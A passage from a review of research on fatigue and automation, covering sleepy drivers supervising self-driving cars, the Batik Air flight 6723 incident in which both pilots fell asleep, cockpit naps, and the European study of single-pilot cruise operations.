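*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes three simulator experiments at NASA with 59 people on their usual sleep schedules. Each person spent about 48 minutes driving by hand and 48 minutes supervising a self-driving car, in random order, on the same day. They kept both hands on the wheel and pressed a button when they saw road signs, so they had a little to do even while supervising. The third group listened to music they had chosen.

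| Measure (manual → supervising) | First experiment | Repeat | With music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements, a sign of falling asleep | 5.0 → 14.5 | 0.8 → 6.9 | 0.8 → 5.8 |
| Sleepiness afterwards, from 1 to 9 | 5.4 → 6.9 | 5.5 → 6.6 | 4.7 → 5.9 |
| Lapses in a five-minute vigilance test afterwards | 1.0 → 2.3 | 0.6 → 1.7 | 0.8 → 0.5 |

Supervising made the same people sleepier in all three experiments. Without music, they also had more than twice as many lapses afterwards. Their average reactions slowed by 16 milliseconds in the first experiment and 22 in the repeat, but only the second change was statistically significant. Flynn-Evans and colleagues compare a slowing of 15 milliseconds with the effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.5 grams per litre. The extra lapses are a better reason for concern than the slower average reactions, because a car at 120 km/h travels less than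 a metre in 22 milliseconds.

These drives took place during the day, when automation had little effect on the Swedish drivers. But the NASA volunteers averaged only about six hours' sleep a night, while the Swedish drivers had slept fully before their daytime drives. Both results would make sense if steering and braking keep an under-slept person alert and automation removes that help. Flynn-Evans and colleagues call this "unmasking" sleepiness.

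Their evidence for a link with lost sleep is weaker than NASA suggests in its public summary, which states that the effects were stronger in people who had slept less. In only one of the three experiments, people who had slept less made reliably more of the eye movements while supervising. In Braunschweig, people who had slept for nearly eight hours also became tired, so a driver with nothing at all to do may become tired without being short of sleep.

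### From the warning to the brake pedal

To take over, a driver has to notice the request, look at the road, move their hands and feet to the controls, work out what is happening, and then steer or brake. Researchers disagree on when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, counts it as complete at the first deliberate input, which usually means turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The review cites an earlier analysis in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

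The Braunschweig study is useful because it timed the steps separately. The request came as heavy rain began. About five seconds later, the vehicle in front braked from 120 to 80 km/h. If the driver did not switch off the automation within ten seconds of the request, the car would slow to a stop or follow the vehicle in front at a safe distance.

| Step | Time by which 90% of the tired drivers had done it |
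|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 1 s |
| Put their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 3–4 s |
| Switched off the automation | 6–7 s |
| Glanced at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Tired drivers looked up quickly, perhaps because they had nothing else to look at. According to UDV, they took about as long to complete the other steps as alert drivers absorbed in another activity had taken in an earlier study with different participants.

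UDV treats glances at the mirror and speedometer as signs that drivers have understood the situation, and suggests that drivers need 12 to 15 seconds of warning, even though most switched off the automation much sooner. The longer warning is a reasonable precaution, but glances measure understanding only indirectly. A driver can check the speedometer without understanding why the car ahead is braking, or can understand why just by watching the road.

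People who had been driving by hand took an average of 10.4 seconds to look at the speedometer after the same warning, compared with 12.2 seconds for those who had been using automation. Vogelpohl and colleagues report this as a clear difference (*p* < 0.01), but the times varied so much from person to person that a simple test on the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.25. Their analysis also accounted for sleep, but sleep would have to explain most of the variation in times to produce such different *p*-values, so the delay needs confirmation.

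### Did too little sleep slow the switch-off?

Drivers who had slept too little took an average of 3.2 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for those who had slept normally. At 120 km/h, a car travels 27 metres in the extra 0.8 seconds. Vogelpohl and colleagues call the difference marginal in their conference abstract. Assuming 15 people in each group, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 seconds faster to 2 seconds slower for the drivers who had slept too little, with a *p*-value of about 0.19.

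This comparison is also weak evidence of how alert drivers differ from tired ones. By the time of the request, the normal sleepers had been in the automated car for about an hour, and their tiredness ratings averaged more than 3. The short sleepers received the request when they reached 3. Both groups were therefore tired, the short sleepers mainly from short sleep and the late hour, and the normal sleepers mainly from monotony. A small difference between them could mean that tiredness hardly matters or that both groups were slow.

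A minority of drivers may also be much slower than the average. In the journal paper, Vogelpohl and colleagues attribute the slower times to about 30% of the short sleepers. If the other 70% matched the normal sleepers' average of 2.4 seconds, the slow ones must have averaged about 5.1 seconds, more than twice as long. A warning time based on the typical driver would suit them badly. Liang and colleagues also find that, in takeover research generally, a few drivers take far longer than the average.

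After switching off the automation, the tired drivers handled the braking car about as well as people who had been driving throughout. They were more likely to stay behind it than to overtake. They may have been slower to see a chance to overtake, but staying behind is also a sensible choice in heavy rain for someone who has only just taken control.

*Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, by Pan, Logan and colleagues, updates a 2022 review by Merlhiot and Bueno and covers 29 studies. Drowsy drivers take longer on average to react to a takeover request, but it is unclear how much worse they then drive. Most experiments involved fairly mild drowsiness, and some repeated the request so often that drivers could get used to it. In one experiment with a simple takeover, drowsiness had no significant effect on timing, and even extremely drowsy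 drivers noticed the request and reacted.

The averages also obscure differences by age. Pan and colleagues found that younger drivers became drowsy more easily, while older drivers took over less well, with slower steering and more collisions. They also conclude that researchers do not yet know how drowsiness affects a takeover. The most likely answer is that it mainly slows thinking, since a loud warning prompts anyone who is awake to look up and grab the wheel. Liang and colleagues note that the time people take to get their hands ready varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A study that stops timing once the driver's hands are ready could easily miss the effect of drowsiness.

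Longer warnings solve only part of the problem. A car doing 120 km/h covers 400 to 500 metres in 12 to 15 seconds, so it can give that much notice only for problems it can predict, such as roadworks marked on its map. Liang and colleagues also found that very long warnings can make takeovers worse, and they cite a concern that drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. For a tired driver, the prediction would have to account for sleepiness.

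### Waking up to a takeover request

In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) tested drivers who were asleep. They asked 24 volunteers to limit their sleep to four hours the night before, then had them nap in a simulator on three evenings while the car drove. The seat reclined to 45 degrees, and the naps could last up to 20, 40 or 60 minutes. At the takeover request, the seat rose, a warning tone sounded and a voice told the driver that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. If the driver had not pressed a button on the wheel by then, the car stopped.

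Takeovers took an average of 16.4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If the times followed a bell curve, about five in six takeovers took longer than the ten seconds the Braunschweig car allowed. The average is only a rough guide to how long drivers take after waking, because it seems to include drives in which people were already awake, and because drivers who know they have 30 seconds may not hurry.

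Brain recordings showed what stage of sleep people were in just before the request. It interrupted the lightest stage ten times, the middle stage 34 times and deep sleep three times. In another 20 of the nap drives, the person was already awake. Tomzig and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of the same experiment, which found that people made more driving errors after waking from the middle or deep stage than when they had already been awake, but did not take reliably longer to take over. People were clearly slower to take over after waking from the lightest stage, though that finding is based on only ten awakenings.

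A quick response to a request to take back control is poor evidence that a driver is fit to drive. If the only test were how soon the driver pressed the button, the car could return control to someone who was about to make mistakes.

People who woke from the middle or deep stage still had more of the slow brain waves typical of sleep during their first 30 seconds of driving, but their hearts beat about ten times a minute faster than those of people who had already been awake. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that stress raised the heart rate while the brain was still waking up. A monitoring system that relied on heart rate alone could therefore misclassify a groggy driver as alert.

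The difference in brain activity was no longer statistically significant after another 30 seconds. The drivers may still not have recovered by then, because sleep inertia usually lasts much longer. They had slept very little the night before, so a rested person who dozes off might recover faster.

*Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) covers the same problem for Level 4 cars, which can reach a safe stop without the driver and might therefore allow sleep. It argues that the several seconds used in distraction research are not enough for someone to adjust the seat, regain control and recover from sleep. A Level 3 driver is not supposed to sleep, but the Braunschweig study shows that some will. Pilots who rest during a flight can face a similar problem if a colleague has to wake them.

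### Why a film might help one driver and delay another

Doing other activities during automated driving could keep drivers awake, but it also takes their eyes, hands or mind off the road. Pan and colleagues found that drivers who did something else were less drowsy, but after a request to take back control they braked later and harder, and came closer to a collision.

An activity that keeps drivers awake could make driving safer even if it lengthens the average time they need to take over. In an invented example, drivers with nothing to do need 4 seconds if awake and 16 if asleep, and one in ten of them falls asleep. Drivers watching a film need 6 seconds but never fall asleep. The idle drivers are faster on average, at 5.2 seconds, but if the car allows 10 seconds, one in ten of them fails to respond in time, while all the film watchers succeed.

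An experiment with a short automated drive would show only the drawback of watching a film, because nobody would have time to fall asleep. The balance between benefit and drawback also depends on the activity. Holding a phone slows drivers more, since they have to put it down before they can steer. UDV suggests using activities that the car controls, so that it can interrupt them when the driver has to take over. Pan and colleagues report that voice assistants and scheduled periods of manual driving helped people stay alert and return to steering sooner.

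Drivers using partial automation can't reasonably watch films, because they have to watch the road. Listening is less of a problem. In the NASA experiment with music, people had no more lapses after supervising than after driving by hand. But they showed many more signs of falling asleep while supervising, and the experiments without music used different people, so it is uncertain how much the music helped. The 2023 experiment with a trivia game and phone calls also showed that less drowsiness does not guarantee faster reactions.

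### Sleepiness is not the same as reliance

None of these experiments shows that sleepy drivers rely more on their cars, because the researchers decided who had automation and usually how the driver should behave. Tomzig and colleagues asked their volunteers to sleep. In Braunschweig, the researchers told drivers that the system would detect every situation that needed a takeover, so a driver who stopped watching was acting on what the researchers had said.

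| Study | Sleepiness | Response to a takeover request | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogelpohl and colleagues | Ratings of the driver's face and posture | Time for each step, and driving afterwards | Not measured |
| Ahlström and colleagues | Self-ratings, eyes, heart and brain activity | Not reported | Not reported |
| Flynn-Evans and colleagues | Self-ratings, eye movements, brain activity and a vigilance test | No requests | Not measured |
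| Tomzig and colleagues | Self-ratings, heart and brain activity | Takeover time, and driving afterwards | Not measured, since drivers slept on instruction |

In their meta-analysis *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) come closer to measuring reliance. They found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when partial automation was on, which leaves more to the car. But the meta-analysis compares driving with and without automation, and does not show whether tired drivers look away more than rested ones.

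NASA mentions that some pilots report using the autopilot as a backup when they are sleepy. These pilots are relying on automation because of fatigue, which may be sensible if they would otherwise fly badly. NASA gives no figure for how many pilots do this or how well they monitor the autopilot afterwards. For drivers, the experiment by Neubauer and colleagues, in which people could switch automation on when they wanted, is more relevant to whether fatigue leads to reliance than any of the sleep studies here, although accounts of its result conflict.

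A direct test would have to put sleepy and rested drivers in a Level 2 car that sometimes fails without warning. If the car drifted towards the next lane, the researchers could record who was watching and who corrected it.

### Drivers who supervise automation for a living

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary drivers in sessions of an hour or less. Professional drivers may work for many hours, often at night and after several days of short sleep. UDV warns that its results do not cover this accumulated sleep loss, which is common among shift workers and lorry drivers, and that these workers might tire sooner or react more slowly. Flynn-Evans and colleagues likewise expect lorry drivers at night to be at greater risk of failing to supervise automation than the drivers in their daytime experiments.

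Simulator research on lorries gives some support to this concern. Drivers report feeling sleepier when their lorry automatically follows another and steers itself than when they drive by hand. This does not show what happens in the tenth hour of a shift. Experienced drivers might have better habits for staying alert, or they might have learned from hundreds of uneventful trips that nothing goes wrong when they stop watching.

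Test operators of automated vehicles have an especially monotonous job because they watch a system that does most of the driving. Flynn-Evans and colleagues argue that expertise does not prevent lapses, citing a fatal crash in which a professional safety driver was supervising a self-driving vehicle. They note, however, that investigators did not identify fatigue as a cause. The crash is therefore evidence about the difficulty of monitoring, not about tired operators in particular.

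### Crashes with a driver who was asleep

In October 2026, a Tesla hit a California Highway Patrol car on Interstate 80 near Fairfield, injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver told the authorities that he had fallen asleep while the car was in self-driving mode, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. But EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* notes that reports differ on whether the automation was active. The Highway Patrol was still investigating in mid-October, so the automation's role is not yet established.

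Even if the account is correct, he might have fallen asleep without the automation. Sleeping drivers may also be easier to notice in automated cars. In an ordinary car, someone who falls asleep usually leaves the lane within seconds, but a car that keeps steering can carry a sleeping driver for miles, long enough for other people to film them. The videos therefore show that drivers fall asleep in automated cars, but not that automation makes falling asleep more common.

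The extra sleepiness does not by itself show that partial automation causes more crashes, because a car that stays in its lane while the driver nods off may prevent some accidents. Ahlström and colleagues leave open whether this benefit outweighs the harm from greater sleepiness. Erin Flynn-Evans, who directs the NASA laboratory, said the lesson of its study was that people who are short of sleep are vulnerable in both self-driving and manual cars, not that one is safer than the other.

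Official findings of overreliance do not always involve sleep. NTSB (2026), a report by the US transport safety investigator, covers crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia that involved Ford's hands-free partial automation. In both, the vehicle recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact. In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. The car was also travelling about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone. A sleeping driver might leave the same record, so vehicle data alone cannot show why a driver failed to respond.

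### Rules on monitoring the driver

In September 2026, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives urged the federal car safety agency to act on the misuse of Tesla's driving systems (*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, Claims Journal, 2026). After the Ford crashes, the NTSB had already called for stronger federal guidelines and performance standards for the safety features of partial automation. It also recommended better driver monitoring, specifically to detect distraction. Cameras that check where a driver is looking may not detect that the driver is becoming sleepy.

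The European Union has gone further and has required a drowsiness warning in all new cars since July 2024, under its General Safety Regulation. Some of these systems detect drowsiness from unsteady steering, which doesn't work while the automation is steering. For automated lane-keeping, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. After a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to bring itself to a stop. Ten seconds was enough for most of the tired drivers in Braunschweig to switch off the automation, but it is less than the 12 to 15 seconds UDV recommends and much less than many people needed in the sleep experiment.

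Rules that require driver monitoring will only help if the monitoring works in automated cars. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies of ways to detect drowsiness, distraction and similar states. Only 12 directly tested Level 3 automation, and another 49 used substitute tasks intended to place similar demands on attention. A system that performs well in published tests may therefore not have been tested on a driver who has spent an hour with nothing to do.

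## Batik Air flight 6723 and pilots who fall asleep while the autopilot flies

An airliner's crew must constantly supervise the autopilot, much as a driver must supervise partial automation. But an airliner has two pilots, and at cruising altitude many minutes can pass without harm while neither is watching. On 25 January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air Airbus A320 were asleep at the same time on a morning flight to Jakarta with 153 passengers.

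Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, issued its final report a year later, the *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2025), which draws on both flight recorders and a detailed history of how the pilots had spent the previous days.

### Two hours of sleep for one pilot, five broken hours for the other

The 32-year-old captain got up at 5:30 a.m. on the day before the flight and went for a run. He was on standby but had no flight until the early hours of the next morning. He slept from about 8 p.m. to 10 p.m. and then got ready for work. The 28-year-old first officer spent that day moving house. He tried to sleep from 7 p.m. until midnight, but woke several times to help with his month-old twins.

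Before departure, the first officer told the captain that he had not had enough rest. Neither pilot reported fatigue to the airline. A company nurse checked their blood pressure, tested them for alcohol and passed both as fit, but those tests can't detect a lack of sleep.

The pilots left Jakarta at 3:14 a.m. for Kendari, in eastern Indonesia. At the captain's suggestion, the first officer slept for about half an hour on the way. On the return flight the first officer was at the controls, and the captain asked to rest. The captain had slept for two of the previous 26 hours.

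| Jakarta time | Event on the return flight |
|---|---|
| 7:05 a.m. | The aircraft takes off from Kendari |
| 7:37 | It reaches 36,000 feet. The pilots take off their headsets and turn up the loudspeaker, and the captain goes to sleep with the first officer's agreement |
| 8:04 | A flight attendant calls the cockpit, and the first officer mentions that the captain is asleep |
| 8:22 | The captain wakes and offers the first officer a rest. He declines, and the captain goes back to sleep |
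| 8:24 | The first officer starts steering around bad weather |
| 8:43 | He acknowledges an instruction from Jakarta's controllers and falls asleep soon afterwards |
| 8:56 | A controller asks how long the aircraft needs to stay on its heading and gets no reply |
| 9:11 | The captain wakes, sees that the aircraft is off course and wakes the first officer |

Controllers called 14 more times after the unanswered question, and crews of other aircraft tried to reach the flight too. *A320, en-route, southeast of Karimunjawa Indonesia, 2024*, a summary of the investigation, reports that the aircraft was about 80 nautical miles (150 km) off course after flying more than 200 nautical miles without contact.

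The radio silence lasted 28 minutes. Nobody called the aircraft for the first 13, so the recordings show only that both pilots slept through roughly the last 15, not that they slept for almost half an hour, as the same summary states. KNKT believes the first officer fell asleep within moments of his last message, which is plausible but hard to prove.

The pilots recovered quickly. The flight data recorder logged a turn to a new heading five seconds before the captain's first call to the controllers, so the pilots began to correct the course before anyone gave them directions. They did this within a minute or so of waking, when sleep inertia is at its worst, and they might have handled a more complicated problem less well. The captain told the controllers that a radio fault had caused the silence and was now fixed, but investigators found the radios in working order. If other crews explain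 silences in the same way, counts based on pilots' own reports will miss some cases of pilots falling asleep.

KNKT partly blames the body clock, citing guidance that night work moves the low point of a pilot's body clock from about 5:20 a.m. to about 8:08, close to when the first officer fell asleep. But he had slept at home on the two previous nights and got up at about eight each morning, and one night of work is unlikely to have moved his body clock by nearly three hours. Too little sleep followed by a night on duty explains the event well enough without such a change.

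### What the autopilot did and did not do

The autopilot kept the aircraft level at 36,000 feet on a heading of 250 degrees, and nobody was hurt. Without the autopilot, a sleeping pilot would have been in danger almost immediately.

The autopilot also took the aircraft off course. It had followed the programmed route until 8:24, when the first officer switched it to a mode that holds a selected heading until a pilot changes the setting. He did this to avoid the weather. If he had fallen asleep half an hour earlier, the aircraft would probably have stayed on its route. The 80-mile deviation therefore depended on the autopilot's mode as much as on how long the pilots slept. On the planned route, the captain might also have had less reason to notice a problem when he woke.

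The autopilot did not answer the radio, judge when the weather was clear, or detect that nobody was supervising it, and KNKT's timeline lists no alarm from the aircraft. In the AutoCAMS experiments, an alarm alerted participants, who were awake, to each fault. On this flight there was no fault to trigger an alarm, and the only prompts were voices on a loudspeaker, which KNKT judged loud enough for a pilot to hear. Both pilots slept through most of the calls. Another aircraft called four times in roughly the last two minutes before the captain woke, and one of those calls may have woken him.

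### Was this reliance?

The first officer fell asleep by accident, so he did not decide at 8:43 to trust the autopilot. He also made no commission error, because the autopilot gave him no wrong advice to accept. Studies of fatigue tend to confuse tiredness, loss of monitoring, checking and accepting advice. This flight shows extreme tiredness and a complete loss of monitoring, but it provides no evidence about the other two.

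The captain chose to sleep, relying mainly on the first officer, who took over the captain's duties as well as his own. This was poor judgement, because the first officer had already told the captain that he was short of sleep. The first officer then misjudged how tired he was when he turned down a second rest, about 20 minutes before he fell asleep.

The case for calling it reliance is stronger for the decision to fly at all. KNKT concludes that pilots probably treated sleeping in flight as a normal way to make up for too little sleep beforehand. This works only because the autopilot does most of the flying in cruise. Pilots who turn up tired because they expect to nap on the way are relying on automation when they plan, whatever they think of it once in the air. As far as its findings show, KNKT did not ask the pilots about this, so this is an inference.

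### The NASA experiment with cockpit naps

Falling asleep in the cockpit was a known problem long before 2024. *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX* (Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues, 1994) cites an earlier study in which observers on long-haul flights saw crew members napping on 5% to 20% of the flights where they had the opportunity, depending on the schedule. Rosekind's team tested whether a planned nap would help by studying 21 pilots of Boeing 747s, which then had a crew of three, on four flights in the middle of a 12-day trip across the Pacific.

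The researchers randomly assigned 12 pilots to a group that could nap in their seats for 40 minutes during cruise, one at a time, while the other two crew members flew. The remaining nine pilots kept working during a matching 40-minute period. The nap group slept during 93% of their breaks, for an average of 26 minutes. They took less than six minutes to fall asleep, about as fast as people who are moderately sleep-deprived.

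All the pilots wore electrodes, and the researchers counted "microevents" during roughly the last 90 minutes of each flight, including the descent and landing. A microevent was a change in brain waves or eye movements that lasted more than five seconds and indicated reduced alertness. Microevents are signs of sleepiness, but not every one is a brief sleep.

| Measure | Nap group (12 pilots) | No-nap group (9 pilots) |
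|---|---|---|
| Microevents near the end of the flights | 34 | 120 |
| Pilots with at least one microevent | 50% | 78% |
| Lapses on the vigilance task in flight | 81 | 124 |

The totals average about 3 microevents per pilot with a nap and 13 without. Rosekind and colleagues report averages of 2.90 and 6.37, so they must have calculated the second figure differently, and the true ratio could be from about two to nearly five. Either way, the difference is large for a nap of less than half an hour. Lapses also increased later in the flight, but only in the group that had not slept.

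Four of the nine pilots in the no-nap group fell asleep during the 40 minutes when they were supposed to be working, some for more than ten minutes. Two NASA researchers were on the flight deck at the time. The lapses are hard to blame on slack attitudes, and they make the first officer's lapse on flight 6723 look much less unusual.

The naps did not change how alert the pilots said they felt, although the recordings and the vigilance task both showed a benefit. Pilots' own judgment of their alertness is therefore a weak basis for deciding who needs to sleep and who can safely stay on watch.

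This small study covered one trip pattern and measured only alertness. The researchers did not introduce an autopilot error or record how often pilots looked at their instruments. A pilot with fewer microevents is more likely to be able to catch a problem, but the experiment can't show whether the rested pilots checked the automation more.

### How sleepy pilots are now

Surveys differ widely on how many pilots have dozed off. *Fatigue in Aviation*, a 2021 review, cites two surveys, one of airline pilots in the Gulf states and one of army pilots, in which 45% said they had ever fallen asleep unintentionally in flight. The share was 21% in another survey of army pilots and 3% among air force crews. These figures depend on how long people have been flying, what they fly and how willing they are to admit falling asleep. They also don't distinguish a pilot who nodded off once in 20 years from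 one who does so every month.

*NASA Study Highlights Short Haul Pilot Fatigue Issues* (Flynn-Evans and Hilditch, 2026) describes a study of 159 pilots at four US airlines, who took short vigilance tests and rated their fatigue while on duty, over 1,921 flights. Each pilot recorded an ordinary trip and one that disrupted the body clock, through either a night flight or a switch between early starts and late finishes. On the disrupted trips, pilots slept about half an hour less, felt more tired and did worse on the tests. The differences were statistically significant but small. Across all the data, fatigue ratings and test performance were worst between about one and four in the morning.

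The small effect may not apply to other airlines. The pilots in the study had an average of 17 hours off between duties because their unions had negotiated better schedules, while US rules require only 10. An airline that plans its rosters up to the legal limit could have much sleepier crews.

On longer flights with three pilots, the timing of rest matters too. *Staying Sharp in the Skies* (Flynn-Evans and Hilditch, 2024) reports a survey of 500 pilots on nearly 800 flights. Pilots who took the second rest break slept more and were more alert at the start of the descent than those who took the third. The rules had required the landing pilot to take the third break, which was sometimes short and often coincided with noisy cabin service. After the study, pilots at the two airlines involved could choose which break to take.

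### Leaving the autopilot on because of sleepiness

The clearest link between fatigue and reliance on automation in aviation is still NASA's remark about sleepy pilots using the autopilot as a backup. It appears in a public article about the driving experiments, with no survey or study cited to support it.

"Backup" could also describe two different habits. One pilot might let the autopilot fly because it is more accurate, and then concentrate on watching the instruments, which is a sensible division of work. Another might leave it on in case they nod off, accepting that there may be nobody watching.

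In cruise, it is hard to tell whether tired pilots rely more on the autopilot, because crews generally use it anyway. Tiredness could make a visible difference during the climb or the approach, when pilots have more choice about flying by hand. Aircraft record when the autopilot is on and in what mode, as the data from flight 6723 show, so an airline could compare how soon the same pilots switch it on after a full night's sleep and at the end of a night duty. Even a clear difference might not be due to tiredness, since night flights also differ in traffic and weather, and airline policy may favour automation in the dark.

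### A quarter of the altitude calls missed

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested how well pilots monitor an aircraft when they have not been deprived of sleep. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. Each acted as the monitoring pilot, who watches the flight while the other pilot controls it, and had to call out as the aircraft approached each assigned altitude.

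The pilots missed 35 of 142 calls, or 25%, and only one pilot missed none. Interruptions caused many of the misses. Pilots made 82% of the calls when they were doing nothing else, but 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. Their performance did not get worse during a flight segment, but the segments averaged only about 16 minutes, which is too short to infer much about a night flight over the Pacific.

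The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Monitoring pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 36% of the time, and this changed little whether their colleague was flying by hand or with full automation. At the highest level of automation, both pilots had much the same job of watching it, yet those in the monitoring role reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time and those in the flying role 21%. Feeling responsible for the aircraft seems to keep pilots' minds on the flight, even when the automation is flying.

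Pilots also seemed to save their daydreaming for quiet periods. During the final approach phase, which had long gaps between altitude calls, they daydreamed mostly in the gaps, so daydreaming caused few missed calls. During the earlier arrival phase, which had hardly any gaps, their minds wandered anyway and they missed more. Keeping stray thoughts to quiet periods takes some self-control, which sleep loss could plausibly weaken, but Casner and Schooler did not vary fatigue. The other pilot was also working for the researchers and had instructions not to volunteer help, so the 25% is not the rate at which a normal crew would miss an altitude.

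Rosekind and colleagues changed how sleepy pilots were but did not measure their monitoring, while Casner and Schooler measured monitoring without changing sleepiness. Caldwell and colleagues came closest to measuring how sleepiness affects monitoring, but their sleep-deprived pilots were watching lights and dials in a computer task. It is also unclear what good crew monitoring looks like. Jarvis (2017) argues in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit* that basic knowledge of how two pilots share monitoring is missing, and that some apparent failures may arise because both pilots are looking at the same things.

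After their driving experiments, Flynn-Evans and colleagues called for research on pilots, and NASA mentioned flight simulators as a possible next step. In 2024, Flynn-Evans and Hilditch wrote that NASA was studying how more automation affects pilots, but the early results they described came from drivers. They nevertheless concluded that automation cannot overcome the need for sleep and that airliners need two rested pilots. Their article appeared in the magazine of a pilots' union that opposes proposals to leave one pilot alone during cruise. The union's position is no reason to dismiss their argument, but a direct test with pilots would make it much stronger.

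### Controlled rest

Controlled rest is a short, planned sleep in the pilot's seat while a colleague flies. It is meant for unexpected tiredness during a flight and is not a substitute for sleeping beforehand. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, US airlines could not use it as of 2019, although Canada and several other countries allowed it.

Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators probing sleeping pilots* describes the captain's sleep on flight 6723 as controlled rest. KNKT does not describe it that way, and calls sleeping in flight to make up for lost sleep an improper practice. The arrangements for the captain's sleep were much looser than those in the NASA experiment.

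| | NASA experiment | Flight 6723 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stayed on watch | Two crew members | One, after five hours of broken sleep |
| Length of the rest | 40 minutes, ended by a researcher | About 45 minutes, then about 49 more, with no set end |
| Before returning to duty | 20 minutes to recover, and a full briefing | Turned the aircraft almost at once |

The number of people left awake matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that a tired pilot on duty is accidentally asleep 2% of the time, independently of the others. With two pilots on duty, both are asleep 0.04% of the time. If one of them is sleeping on purpose, nobody is awake 2% of the time, 50 times as often. A third crew member brings the figure back to 0.04%, and Rosekind and colleagues recommended naps only for crews of three. In reality the risks are not independent, because the same roster tires everyone on board.

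Controlled rest can still make sense for two pilots, because the alternative may be two exhausted people at landing, when a lapse is far more dangerous than in cruise. But somebody should check on the pilot who stays awake. Batik Air already required attendants to check the cockpit every 30 minutes but didn't specify how. The crew treated an 8:29 call, in which the first officer asked about turbulence, as one of these checks. If an attendant had looked in at 8:59, when the next check was due, the silence could have ended about 12 minutes sooner. The airline has since written a detailed procedure for the checks.

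### Limits on working hours

Rules on duty time are meant to prevent tiredness. The US rule, Part 117, caps the length of a duty according to when it starts and how many flights it includes, as Hilditch, Flynn-Evans and colleagues (2023) explain in *Focus group study of US pilots on fatigue in short-haul flight operations*. Indonesia's rules limit most duties to 14 hours and require one day off in seven. Batik Air's manual required at least nine hours of rest before a normal duty.

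The captain of flight 6723 had had 35 hours off and the first officer 53, several times the minimum. Minimum rest rules give pilots time to sleep but can't ensure that they do. NTSB's *Reduce Fatigue-Related Accidents* makes the same point, citing home circumstances and personal choices. A captain who naturally wakes at 5:30 a.m. will also struggle to get a full night's sleep before reporting at 1:25 the next morning, however many hours he has free. KNKT fairly faults both men for using their rest badly, but it also found that Batik Air had never told pilots how much sleep to get or to plan their sleep around night duty, and recommended that the airline do both.

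Duty limits and controlled rest are worth having, because a pilot who is asleep checks nothing. In the formula for accepting wrong advice, *c* is then zero, so the pilot's skill at spotting errors makes no difference. Neither safeguard tests what pilots do once they are awake. In Berlin, it was the rested students who grew lax with an aid that had never been wrong, and a rested crew with a reliable autopilot could do the same. An airline could keep every pilot within the limits, record excellent scores on the vigilance task, and still not know whether its crews would notice the autopilot levelling off at the wrong altitude.

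## The European study of leaving one pilot alone on long-haul flights

On flight 6723, one pilot slept by agreement while his tired colleague flew alone. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a more carefully planned version of this as a routine practice on long-haul flights. Two pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but for long stretches of the cruise, one would fly alone with a high level of automation while the other slept. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO.

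The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit during part of a long-haul flight could be as safe as keeping two there throughout. The *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, June 2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

### The manufacturers' case

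Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage the cruise. They would add systems to detect an incapacitated pilot, keep the aircraft stable and alert the sleeping colleague. In the version the researchers studied, one pilot flies alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time the other pilot needs to wake up and get a briefing. That allows much longer sleep than controlled rest, which European guidance limits to 45 minutes.

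Whether eMCO would give pilots more rest depends on how many pilots the flight carries now. On a flight with only two, it would give each of them a proper chance to sleep. But many long-haul flights carry a third or fourth pilot, so some can sleep in bunks while two stay in the cockpit. One aim of eMCO is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, and a pilot who loses a relief colleague may sleep no more than before. Zon and Roelen could not determine whether pilots would be less tired.

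In *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance*, van Drongelen, Marsman and colleagues (2024) write that manufacturers have also suggested the extra rest could justify longer working hours. The researchers found no data to support this. Longer hours could also give a struggling pilot a strong reason not to ask for help. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because both pilots had rested, waking one early might force the crew to land somewhere else.

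### What earlier research could predict

Van Drongelen and colleagues found no adequate study of pilots who spend long periods alone in the cockpit. The closest evidence comes from flights with two pilots, where alertness fell to 70% of its basic level after 8.4 hours by day and 3.5 hours by night. A 2.5-hour shift fits within both limits only if it starts at the beginning of the flight. A pilot who starts a shift alone two hours into a night flight would reach the 3.5-hour mark 90 minutes later.

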